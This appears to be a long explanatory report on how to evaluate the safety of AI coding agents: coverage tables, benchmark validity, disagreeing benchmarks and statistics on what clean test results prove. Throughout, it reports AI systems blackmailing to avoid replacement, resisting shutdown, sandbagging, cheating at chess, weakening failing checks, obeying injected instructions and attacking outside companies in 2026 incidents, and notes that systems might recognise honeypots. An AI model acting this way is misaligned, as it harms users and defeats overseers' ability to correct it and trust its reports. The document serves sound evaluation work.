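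The remedy seems fairly simple. Chen stored the rules separately and added them back after compaction, and Wang and colleagues did the same. The violation rate in Chen's basic test returned to zero, and Wang and colleagues preserved over 90 per cent of the instructions. A developer who adopts this fix still has to test it in the finished product, in sessions long enough to trigger compaction.

### What a benchmark with 94 risk dimensions adds

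Another way to fill gaps is to build a much broader benchmark. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticised existing benchmarks for concentrating on known hazards and relying too much on recycled data. Their benchmark, developed mainly at institutes in Beijing, covers 94 risk dimensions, ranging from privacy and hate speech to laboratory accidents, robots, environmental damage and loss of control over AI. They tested 22 models, though not every model on every dimension.

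This breadth is useful because a model can do very well in one area and badly in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no harmful answers to direct requests in the basic content categories, but it had the worst result of all 22 models on robot safety, carrying out 69 per cent of the unsafe instructions. GPT-5.2 had the best robot safety result, carrying out 9 per cent, but it failed every test of whether a model responds properly when a human interrupts it. Tong and colleagues wrote the interruption test themselves because they could find no standard one. A suite limited to well-studied areas would have missed both weaknesses.

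But the benchmark also inherits the limits of older ones, because four of its five dimensions for autonomous agents reuse existing benchmarks. To test whether humans can supervise work that is too hard for them to check, it uses GPQA, a set of very hard questions. The answers give some evidence about a model's knowledge and reasoning, but little about whether an agent would mislead its supervisor. For harmful side effects, it uses Agent-SafetyBench, which was already among the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues coded, so a developer who ran both benchmarks would count the same evidence twice.

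Tong and colleagues wrote only 140 test cases for seven kinds of social risk, including deception and manipulation, or about 20 for each. Their new cases for catastrophic risks all use a question-and-answer format. For example, the model reads about a situation in which it could copy itself to another computer and writes a response, but it has no computer to copy itself to, so its response has no consequences.

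ForesightSafety Bench would add many rows but few columns to a coverage table. A developer can use its 94 dimensions as a checklist when drawing up threat models, but should be much more cautious about marking any of them as tested in depth based on the benchmark alone. Tong and colleagues want further work on how these risks appear in more complex settings, particularly those with several agents or physical robots.

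### A coverage table for the coding agent

Suppose the developer of the coding agent sorts its 100 scenarios by threat model. In 40, the agent comes across a password it should not use. In another 30, it can weaken a failing check so that the program appears to work. In 20, a file contains hidden malicious instructions, and in the last 10, the agent can publish a package to an imitation server. After reading about compaction, the developer adds a fifth threat model, in which the agent loses a rule it was given at the start of the job.

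The columns are the setting the developer has already tested and four conditions that customers will add. Tools do not need a column, because the developer tests with the same tools customers will have.

| Threat model | One copy, one hour | Job impossible with its permissions | After compaction | Many copies, shared server | Route to outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a password it finds | In depth | Touched | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
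| Weakens a failing check | In depth | Touched | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a file | In depth | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Publishes an altered package | Touched | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Breaks a rule given at the start | Touched | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

"Touched" covers several different weaknesses here. A few of the password and failing-check scenarios are impossible to complete without cheating, but the developer did not intend this, and there are too few to learn much from. The publishing scenarios end before another copy could install the package. Many scenarios include a rule, such as asking for approval before publishing, but none was designed to test whether the agent follows it.

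All 2,000 sessions fall into seven of the 25 cells. Another 2,000 sessions of the same kind would make the developer more confident about those seven cells but provide no evidence about the other 18.

The developer could raise the share of filled cells just by splitting a well-tested row in two, so the share doesn't measure safety. A more useful question is which empty cells cover situations customers will encounter first. Compaction and impossible jobs will probably arise on the first day, because there will be 10,000 sessions and agents will lack some of the permissions they need. The column for many copies will take more work to fill, but the developer already knows that up to 500 copies will share a server. Some cells can stay empty. For example, it is hard to see how a route to outside systems would make an agent more likely to weaken a check in its own repository, and the developer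 can record that as its reason for not testing the combination. A reviewer can then disagree with the reason, which would be impossible if the table left the cell out.

The table also treats the conditions one at a time, whereas the Hugging Face attack combined impossible tasks, long runs, a shared server and a way out. Since each of these four conditions can be present or absent, there are 16 combinations for each threat model, or 80 across all five. The developer may not have the resources to test them all.

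The developer can start with five settings: the original one, which has none of the four conditions, and four others that each include three conditions and leave out a different one. Together, these settings cover every combination of present and absent for each pair of conditions. A sixth setting should include all four conditions, because some customers will use the agent that way. If the agent misbehaves in the sixth setting but not in the one without the shared server, the developer has a first clue that the server may be part of the cause.

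### Risks that nobody has thought of

The rows of a table like this can only list risks that people have thought of, so testers who rely on them may miss the risks that matter most. Before July 2026, for example, a tester would probably not have written a row for agents that attack an outside company to find out how their own test is scored.

The objection applies less to the columns, because they describe how people will use the product. The developer knows that 500 copies will work for up to 48 hours on one server, even if it cannot predict a message board or an attack. If the column for many copies is empty, the developer can see that nobody has tested that condition.

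The developer should add a row for any other serious behaviour. Someone then has to read transcripts from every column without a particular failure in mind, since a scoring rule for stolen passwords would not detect agents leaving one another messages. Some evidence suggests that open-ended methods can work. Yu and colleagues classed two benchmarks as finding unforeseen risks, and the risks these had found included undesirable behaviour that increases with a model's size and herd behaviour in groups of agents. But two benchmarks out of 210 are limited evidence, and they don't show how many unforeseen risks such methods miss.

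The list of conditions can also be incomplete. Few testers would have thought to include their own mistakes, such as the misconfigured prompt in some of AISI's runs. Testers often learn about such conditions from incidents. After each incident, in their own tests or someone else's, they should add the condition to the table and check which of their earlier clean results came from runs without it.

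## Checking what a benchmark score says about safety

A test can fill the right cell of a coverage table and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the coding agent's developer writes new scenarios in which the agent cannot finish its job with the permissions it has, and the test records no use of the colleague's password. This result alone doesn't show that the agent leaves other people's passwords alone. The agent may never have found the password, or it may have used the password and the judge model did not count that as a failure. The score has construct validity only if the developer can rule out explanations like these.

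Psychologists face the same problem with personality questionnaires. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of an extraversion questionnaire, which is valid only if people who score high also behave in an extraverted way outside the test. The questionnaire must also be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated, but a reliable test can still be invalid. For example, a judge model that never detects a stolen password will return the same clean result every time.

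Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 79 have definitions or measures tied to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Users of the other 131 have to work out what the score means.

### From a refusal to a real harm

Many safety benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Developers want to know how much harm the model will cause. To estimate this from the refusal rate, they have to assume that the rate indicates how often the model produces unsafe output, and that the frequency of unsafe output indicates how often people get hurt.

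Whether a model refuses a harmful request does not reliably show whether it behaved safely. A model may accept the request and give a useless answer. It can also refuse in words and still act, like the agent Li and colleagues describe that declines to explain malware but runs a command that downloads and starts it. If every refusal counts as safe, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks in their review have no measure of useful work that would reveal this. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests will also miss the harmful answers that some harmless-looking prompts produce.

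Even a correct count of unsafe outputs is a poor measure of harm, because harm also depends on how often the situation arises and how bad the consequences are. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79 per cent) use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. Under pass-or-fail scoring, sending an unnecessary notification counts the same as transferring $10,000 to the wrong account.

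Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a model's labels, or give no reason. Readers of those benchmarks cannot tell how much worse a harm graded 4 is than one graded 2.

The coding agent's developer also uses a pass-or-fail measure when it counts "serious failures". It should write down what makes a failure serious before anyone reads the transcripts. Using a colleague's password to read a file is bad, but using it to publish a package that 499 other copies of the agent install is much worse.

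### Weighting failures by how often the situation arises

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for the fact that some harmful requests are much more common than others:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions.

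| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Calibrated frequency | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 0.000069 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 0.0115 | 11,500 |

These figures differ from the table in the paper's main text, which gives 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content. With the refusal rates printed beside those numbers, the formula instead gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content. A longer table in the appendix shows that the main table swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results but not their shares of requests. The appendix figures follow from the formula, so the table above uses them. A reader of the main text alone would think that violent content was the largest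 exposure, when the figure for sexual content is almost ten times as high.

The model fails to refuse requests for sexual content about nine times as often as requests about self-harm, but after the correction, users encounter failures on sexual content about a thousand times as often as failures on self-harm. This is only a rough estimate of exposure, because it treats every unrefused request as harmful and assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat's users may not be typical. The formula also leaves out severity, and a rare failure on self-harm could matter more than many failures on sexual content.

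To include severity, they worked through a copyright example. On a platform with 3.65 million requests a year, they assumed that 1 per cent are attempts to get round the safeguards, that 0.6 per cent of these succeed, that 0.2 per cent of the successes lead to legal action and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year in awards, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. But they had no figure for how many of the attempts concern copyright, so they counted all of them. They also used a typical award, although a few enormous awards make the average much higher. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes these assumptions visible, which reporting only the 0.6 per cent failure rate would not do.

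When estimating a model's potential harm, the number of users can matter more than the score. In a small test of how models respond to teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers about suicide attempts at the same rate, 12.5 per cent. But they estimated the potential harm from Sol at about 14 times that from Claude, mostly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT.

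For an agent, the developer can replace "requests" with "situations" in the formula. Suppose a new test finds that the coding agent uses a forbidden password in 1 per cent of sessions where the job is impossible without it. If 5 per cent of the 10,000 daily sessions involve such a job, the developer should expect about five incidents a day. It could estimate the 5 per cent from the logs of an earlier product. If the test finds no failures, the formula predicts zero incidents, so the developer has to use an upper limit on the failure rate instead, which depends on the number of sessions tested.

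### Four benchmarks that rank the same models differently

If several safety benchmarks all measured the same property, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Li and colleagues checked this with twelve models and four agent benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target.

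They measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models from safest to least safe, and the analyst adds up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones, whereas disagreement makes the totals bunch together. W compares the observed spread with the largest possible one. For *m* benchmarks and *n* models without ties,

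W = 12S ÷ [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that every model has the same total. Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, because chance alone makes some totals differ.

Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.94, so unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94 per cent of the time. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in their table, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is still below 0.25 and does not change the conclusion.

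The check is too small to prove that the benchmarks have nothing in common. It covers only eleven models, because Llama 4 Maverick could not complete AgentHarm. With four benchmarks and eleven models, W must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the check could easily miss weak agreement. InjecAgent also did almost nothing to distinguish the models, since ten of them failed no cases and the other failed one case in 50. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 ranks above Claude Opus 4.6 because it failed two cases and Claude failed three.

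Some of the differences are too large for small samples to explain. Grok 4.20 had the highest unsafe rate on AgentHarm (74 per cent) and ODCV-Bench (67 per cent), but the lowest on AgentDojo (40 per cent). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest unsafe rate on ODCV-Bench (12 per cent), but failed every case on AgentDojo. These results need not contradict each other, because refusing a criminal's request and ignoring a malicious email may be separate skills. But a good score on one of these benchmarks is not enough to call a model safe.

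The disagreement between the two tests of hidden instructions is harder to accept. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the attacker in every AgentDojo case and no InjecAgent case. Li and colleagues believe that the AgentDojo result is a genuine weakness, partly because model rankings were consistent across four of its simulated workplaces. Consistent rankings show that the measurement is reliable, but a scoring fault that affected every workplace, such as counting success as failure, could produce them too. When two tests of the same risk disagree this much, the developer should read transcripts from both before trusting either result.

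### Results that depend on the set-up or the scoring

In the benchmark by Hopman and colleagues, the scheming rate fell from 59 to 3 per cent when the testers removed one tool. Li and colleagues note that more oversight could also raise the rate by up to 25 per cent, though most people would expect it to lower the rate.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. METR publishes "time horizons", which estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating, so reporting only one figure would have hidden the difference.

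Definitions can also make behaviour look worse than it is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study in which models played chess against a powerful program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which is clearly cheating. But the study also counted an unexpected move as a hack, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. By that definition, a model that simply plays badly could look dishonest.

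The coding agent's developer faces a similar choice. Suppose that in 30 of its 2,000 sessions the agent opened the file with the password and tried to log in, but the login failed. The developer could count only successful logins and report no serious failures, or count attempts as well and report a failure rate of 1.5 per cent. If the choice is debatable, the developer should publish both results.

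### Safety scores that follow general ability

A model can get a better safety score just by becoming more capable. If a benchmark counts false statements, for example, a model that knows more will make fewer of them, whether or not it has become more honest. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. A developer can check a safety benchmark for this problem by comparing many models' scores on it with their scores on general capability tests. If the two rise together almost perfectly, the benchmark adds little information beyond the capability scores.

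Later work on agents complicates this, because greater ability can also make a safety score worse. Li and colleagues describe WASP, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on web agents, in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 per cent of cases. Agents often started to follow the attacker's instructions but could not finish, so a more capable agent of the same kind would be more dangerous. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". In AgentMisalignment, a benchmark of behaviour such as avoiding oversight, more capable agents misbehaved more on average.

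Li and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to compare agents that do equally well at useful work, and to report how closely safety scores follow general ability. As a simpler first check, the coding agent's developer can give the agent explicit permission to use the password and see whether the agent finds it and logs in. The clean score is evidence of restraint only if the agent nearly always succeeds when it has permission.

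### Why questionnaire answers do not stand in for behaviour

In many benchmarks, a model reads a description of a situation and says what it would do. In one, the model is a babysitter who has to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Almost any model can pick the right answer, so a correct answer seems to reveal little about how a model would act as an agent with access to a company's computers.

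Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain why such answers may not apply to agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model information and carries out its commands. To infer an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire, a tester has to assume that the model's answers would still hold inside the scaffold, even though four things change there.

A questionnaire gives a model different information than it would receive as a real agent. The questionnaire might state that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. A real agent would receive lunch plans, office chat and company documents, with the news of its replacement somewhere in an email, and nobody would point out the chance to copy itself or the moral issue.

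An agent can also build long actions out of small commands, each of which may look harmless, rather than only choose from a list. It gets feedback after every step and can adapt, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one reply. The scaffold also changes how the model works by giving it a memory and prompting it to plan.

Some evidence suggests that these differences matter. Models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model's answers about the same situation differ, at least one is a wrong prediction of what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which agents carried out harmful requests that the same models usually refused in conversation. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent.

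Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most persuasive evidence is the MacDiarmid result, in which the same model gave good answers and behaved badly. Other evidence in their paper is less direct. For example, they cite studies showing that tools make models more accurate, but this doesn't show that tools make models behave worse. They accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

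A questionnaire can still show whether a model knows a rule. If the coding agent's model answers that using a colleague's password is fine, the developer has learned something important with little effort. An answer that it would never use one is much less useful, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that the attack was outside their task.

### Contrived scenarios and missing controls

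Testers can get closer to real behaviour by placing an agent in a staged situation and watching what it does. But the situation can leave the agent almost no option except to behave badly. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI made this criticism of research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge.

They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers were delighted when Washoe, a chimpanzee, saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Earlier researchers had collected impressive anecdotes but not worked out how often such signs would occur by chance.

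A well-known story about GPT-4 has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model had tried to hire an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA and had lied to him about being blind. Accounts of the episode often omitted that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing for the model. The full prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

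Other studies lacked the right comparison. In an influential study of sandbagging, researchers instructed or trained models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that models that simply follow instructions would be expected to do the same. They suggest a similar explanation for some reports of models resisting shutdown, where the model was told both to finish a task and to let itself be switched off. A model given conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend, might waver in the same way.

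They also criticise Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which models blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. The scenario put heavy pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite the experiment's blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent as evidence of how badly agents can behave. The 96 per cent figure shows what a model may do under those conditions, but it doesn't measure how often a deployed agent would face them.

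Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that a single example is enough when the worst case is catastrophic. They agree that an example can draw attention to a danger, but testers have to reproduce it to find out whether it reflects a tendency or an accident. Another objection is that models improve so quickly that careful studies arrive too late. They accept that there is a trade-off between speed and care, but think researchers have favoured speed too much.

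They also consider the reply that an ability to scheme is dangerous whether or not a model is inclined to use it. They answer that a model with the ability but not the inclination is a lesser risk, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This distinction is sound, but it is less comforting after July 2026, when many of OpenAI's agents looked for ways round an explicit rule to attack only through the named weakness.

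Those events are also evidence that models misbehave outside scenarios written to tempt them, since nobody designed the exercises to see whether agents would attack Hugging Face or invent false identities. But the agents were mostly trying to complete the tasks they had been given, so the events are better evidence of recklessness than of scheming to pursue their own goals.

Researchers have since addressed some of the criticism. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 study of shutdown resistance with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which Grok 4 resisted 97 per cent of the time. This is far more than anecdotal evidence, but we cannot tell from the resistance rate alone why a model resists. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the features of a scenario separately and distinguishes between scheming that agents choose and scheming they can carry out with guidance. Its weaknesses are that another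 model simulates the tools' responses and that the tested models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

The coding agent's developer can add controls to its own scenarios at little cost. For the password scenario, it could run the following versions.

| Version | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|
| The agent has permission to use the password | Whether it can find and use the password at all |
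| The job is possible without the password | Whether it uses the password when it has no need to |
| The job is impossible without the password | Whether being stuck leads it to break the rule |
| The job is impossible, and the user insists on success | How much the user's pressure contributes |
| The job is impossible without a software library that the user has ruled out for reasons of style | Whether it breaks any inconvenient rule, or treats passwords differently |

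If the agent uses the password only when the user insists on success, the developer should find out how often customers write instructions like that. If the agent breaks the rule about the library as often as the rule about the password, the problem is not specific to security, and the developer should expect it in jobs that don't involve passwords.

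## Working out how much a clean result proves

Suppose the coding agent's developer fixes these weaknesses in its tests, and 2,000 new sessions contain no serious failure. Customers will start 10,000 sessions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test could happen daily. The developer needs to know how high the failure rate could be despite the clean result.

### What a single failure settles

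*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper bound. A test that fails to find a capability may only have used the wrong method.

On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo at first passed 5 per cent of the tests that involved exploiting a common type of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it passed 71 per cent on its first try and all of them when allowed several tries.

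The same asymmetry applies to tests of what a system tends to do. Testers sometimes set up a honeypot, a situation in which an AI system could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can show that a system is misaligned but cannot show that it is aligned, since a capable system might recognise the test.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is about what a system might do under any conditions, including untested ones. The developer can also ask how often the agent fails in situations like the ones tested, which is a narrower question. They accept that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, so a clean result can put an upper limit on that failure rate.

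### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a session contains a serious failure. If sessions are independent, the probability that *n* sessions are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 2,000 clean sessions, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. At 10,000 sessions a day, that would be 15 serious failures a day.

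If the true rate were higher than 0.15 per cent, at least 95 per cent of such tests would have found a failure. The true rate could still be zero, so the result does not mean that 15 failures a day are likely. Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning, in 1983, that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

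The developer can also turn the calculation round and ask how often a test of this size would miss a given failure rate.

| True failure rate | Failures at 10,000 sessions a day | Chance that 2,000 independent sessions are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 a day | Almost zero |
| 0.15% | 15 a day | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 a day | 14% |
| 0.01% | 1 a day | 82% |
| 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 98% |

An agent that caused one serious failure a day would therefore pass this test about four times out of five.

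A clean result is still evidence about the failure rate, but its strength depends on which rates are being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible rates. The chance of 2,000 clean sessions is 14 per cent if the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and 37 per cent if it is 0.05 per cent. A clean result therefore cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 2.7. If the choice is between 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, the odds fall by only about a tenth.

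When failures are common enough to expect, their absence is strong evidence. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 per cent with one of 0.5 per cent and calculates that 520 prompts with no harmful answers provide 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 prompts with a single harmful answer. For harms rarer than about 0.13 per cent, the result with the single harmful answer is the stronger evidence.

A test that tries harder to provoke harm can also provide stronger evidence than a larger one. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model cause harm, that would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1 per cent of the time and safe ones 0.05 per cent. The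 campaign's success rates are invented, and testers would have to measure the real ones on models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

### Twenty variants of one scenario

The limit of 0.15 per cent holds only if the sessions are independent, but the developer ran 20 variants of each of 100 scenarios. Variants of one scenario tend to give the same result, so each adds less information than a new scenario would.

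Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of variants per scenario, and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. It is 0 if the results from variants of one scenario are no more alike than those from different scenarios, and 1 if all variants of a scenario always give the same result. With 20 variants and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 2,000 sessions then count as about 190 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6 per cent, or nearly 160 failures a day.

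Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the rule of three is only a rough approximation. The design effect describes how clustering makes an average less precise, which is a different matter from how it changes the chance of seeing no failures at all. Kaur recommends a model such as the beta-binomial, which gives each scenario its own failure rate and lets those rates vary. Applying both methods to the coding agent gives these limits:

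| *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent number of sessions | Upper limit, rough method | Upper limit, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 690 | 0.43% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 190 | 1.6% | 0.83% |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 3% | 3% |

The rough method is more cautious here, but both methods give a limit several times higher than 0.15 per cent when *ρ* is 0.5.

The developer cannot estimate *ρ* from a clean result, because every session had the same outcome. It could estimate *ρ* from something the agent does more often, such as opening the file that contains the password, and assume that serious failures cluster similarly. Otherwise it should report the limit for *ρ* = 1, which treats the test as 100 sessions. Writing more scenarios with fewer variants each would lower the limit without adding sessions.

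Even a correct limit applies only to situations like those in the test. If customers' jobs differ from the developer's 100 scenarios in ways that affect failures, the 2,000 clean sessions put no limit on the failure rate in those jobs. Test prompts can differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

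### From one hour to forty-eight

So far, the calculation has treated a customer's session as equivalent to a test session, but a test session lasts one hour and a customer's session can last 48 hours. The developer should therefore also count exposure, the total time during which the agent could have failed. The 2,000 test sessions add up to 2,000 hours of exposure.

If the chance of failure is the same in every hour and the sessions are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 per cent per hour. Over 48 hours, this becomes 1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁴⁸, or about 7 per cent per session. If all 10,000 daily sessions ran for the full 48 hours, the clean result would be compatible with about 700 failures a day, not 15.

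But there is little reason to expect a constant failure rate. As a job goes on, the software may drop a safety rule when summarising, a password may expire, or the agent may run out of legitimate things to try. Anthropic's models had been working for about 10 to 34 hours in the runs that led to breaches. Suppose the coding agent never fails in its first 30 hours and then has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each later hour. About one in six 48-hour sessions would end in failure, but every one-hour test would be clean, however many the developer ran. One-hour tests don't observe these later hours, so they can't put an upper limit on the failure rate there unless the developer assumes the rate is constant.

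The developer could use the same 2,000 hours to run 41 sessions of 48 hours. If all 41 were clean, the upper limit would again be about 7 per cent per session, but the developer would not have to assume that hour 30 is like hour 1. However, 41 sessions can cover at most 41 scenarios. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 clean sessions, or 14,400 hours.

If 500 copies share a package server for 48 hours, the developer collects 24,000 hours of exposure but only one observation of failures that spread between copies. Similarly, Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as one trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the model's last reply. To learn how often groups of copies go wrong, the developer has to start separate groups on separate servers.

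### Applying the formulas to the 2026 incidents

In its July review, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one incident in 10,000 similar runs is

1 − (1 − 3/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 19 per cent

A test programme five times the size of the coding agent's would therefore find nothing about four times out of five. The estimated chance of finding something is based on only three incidents, so its 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 4 to 46 per cent.

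The answer also depends on what counts as one event. The three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Counting runs instead of incidents raises the chance from 19 to 35 per cent, but it treats those four closely related runs as independent. Both calculations also assume that every run was equally likely to lead to a breach, although the model had less reason to look elsewhere when its practice target worked properly. They further assume that Anthropic had found every case, but it later found another breach that its July review had missed.

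At AISI, agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The interval assumes that all runs had the same failure rate and did not affect one another, but neither was true.

Splitting the runs by model deals with the first problem. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, which gives an interval of 11 to 35 per cent. Five models took none in a total of 44 runs, so the upper limit for them is just under 7 per cent if they share the same rate. But the runs still affected one another, so the interval for Mythos 5 is too narrow.

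### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Testing at the scale of real use is usually too expensive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in a small test. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to that query will show the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than recording only whether the model failed. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in almost every response and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying.

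Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain more extreme ones. The method measures how quickly the highest probabilities rise within a small set and assumes that the trend continues. It has four steps:

1. For each query, convert the elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). A higher probability gives a higher score.
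2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate *S*, the share of queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, to these ten points.
4. To forecast the riskiest query among *n*, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Then convert the score back into a probability. (The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in this formula, but the equation it comes from requires a plus.)

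The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values approximately follow one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues had some theoretical reasons to expect this distribution but relied mainly on checking that the forecasts worked.

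For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the threshold elicitation probability, *p*, is 0.1 per cent for the top 1 per cent of queries and 1 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then reduces −ln *p* by a third.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Expected highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
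| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

A developer can use the same line to forecast the share of queries above a chosen threshold, or the chance of at least one failure across all queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method of fitting a log-normal curve to all the queries was wrong by a factor of about 250. Of the new method's forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent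 for the simpler method. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence.

Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a threshold were better, typically off by a factor of six. In most of these experiments, though, the team measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a query that worked more than half the time turned up only in the larger set, the method predicted this 75 per cent of the time.

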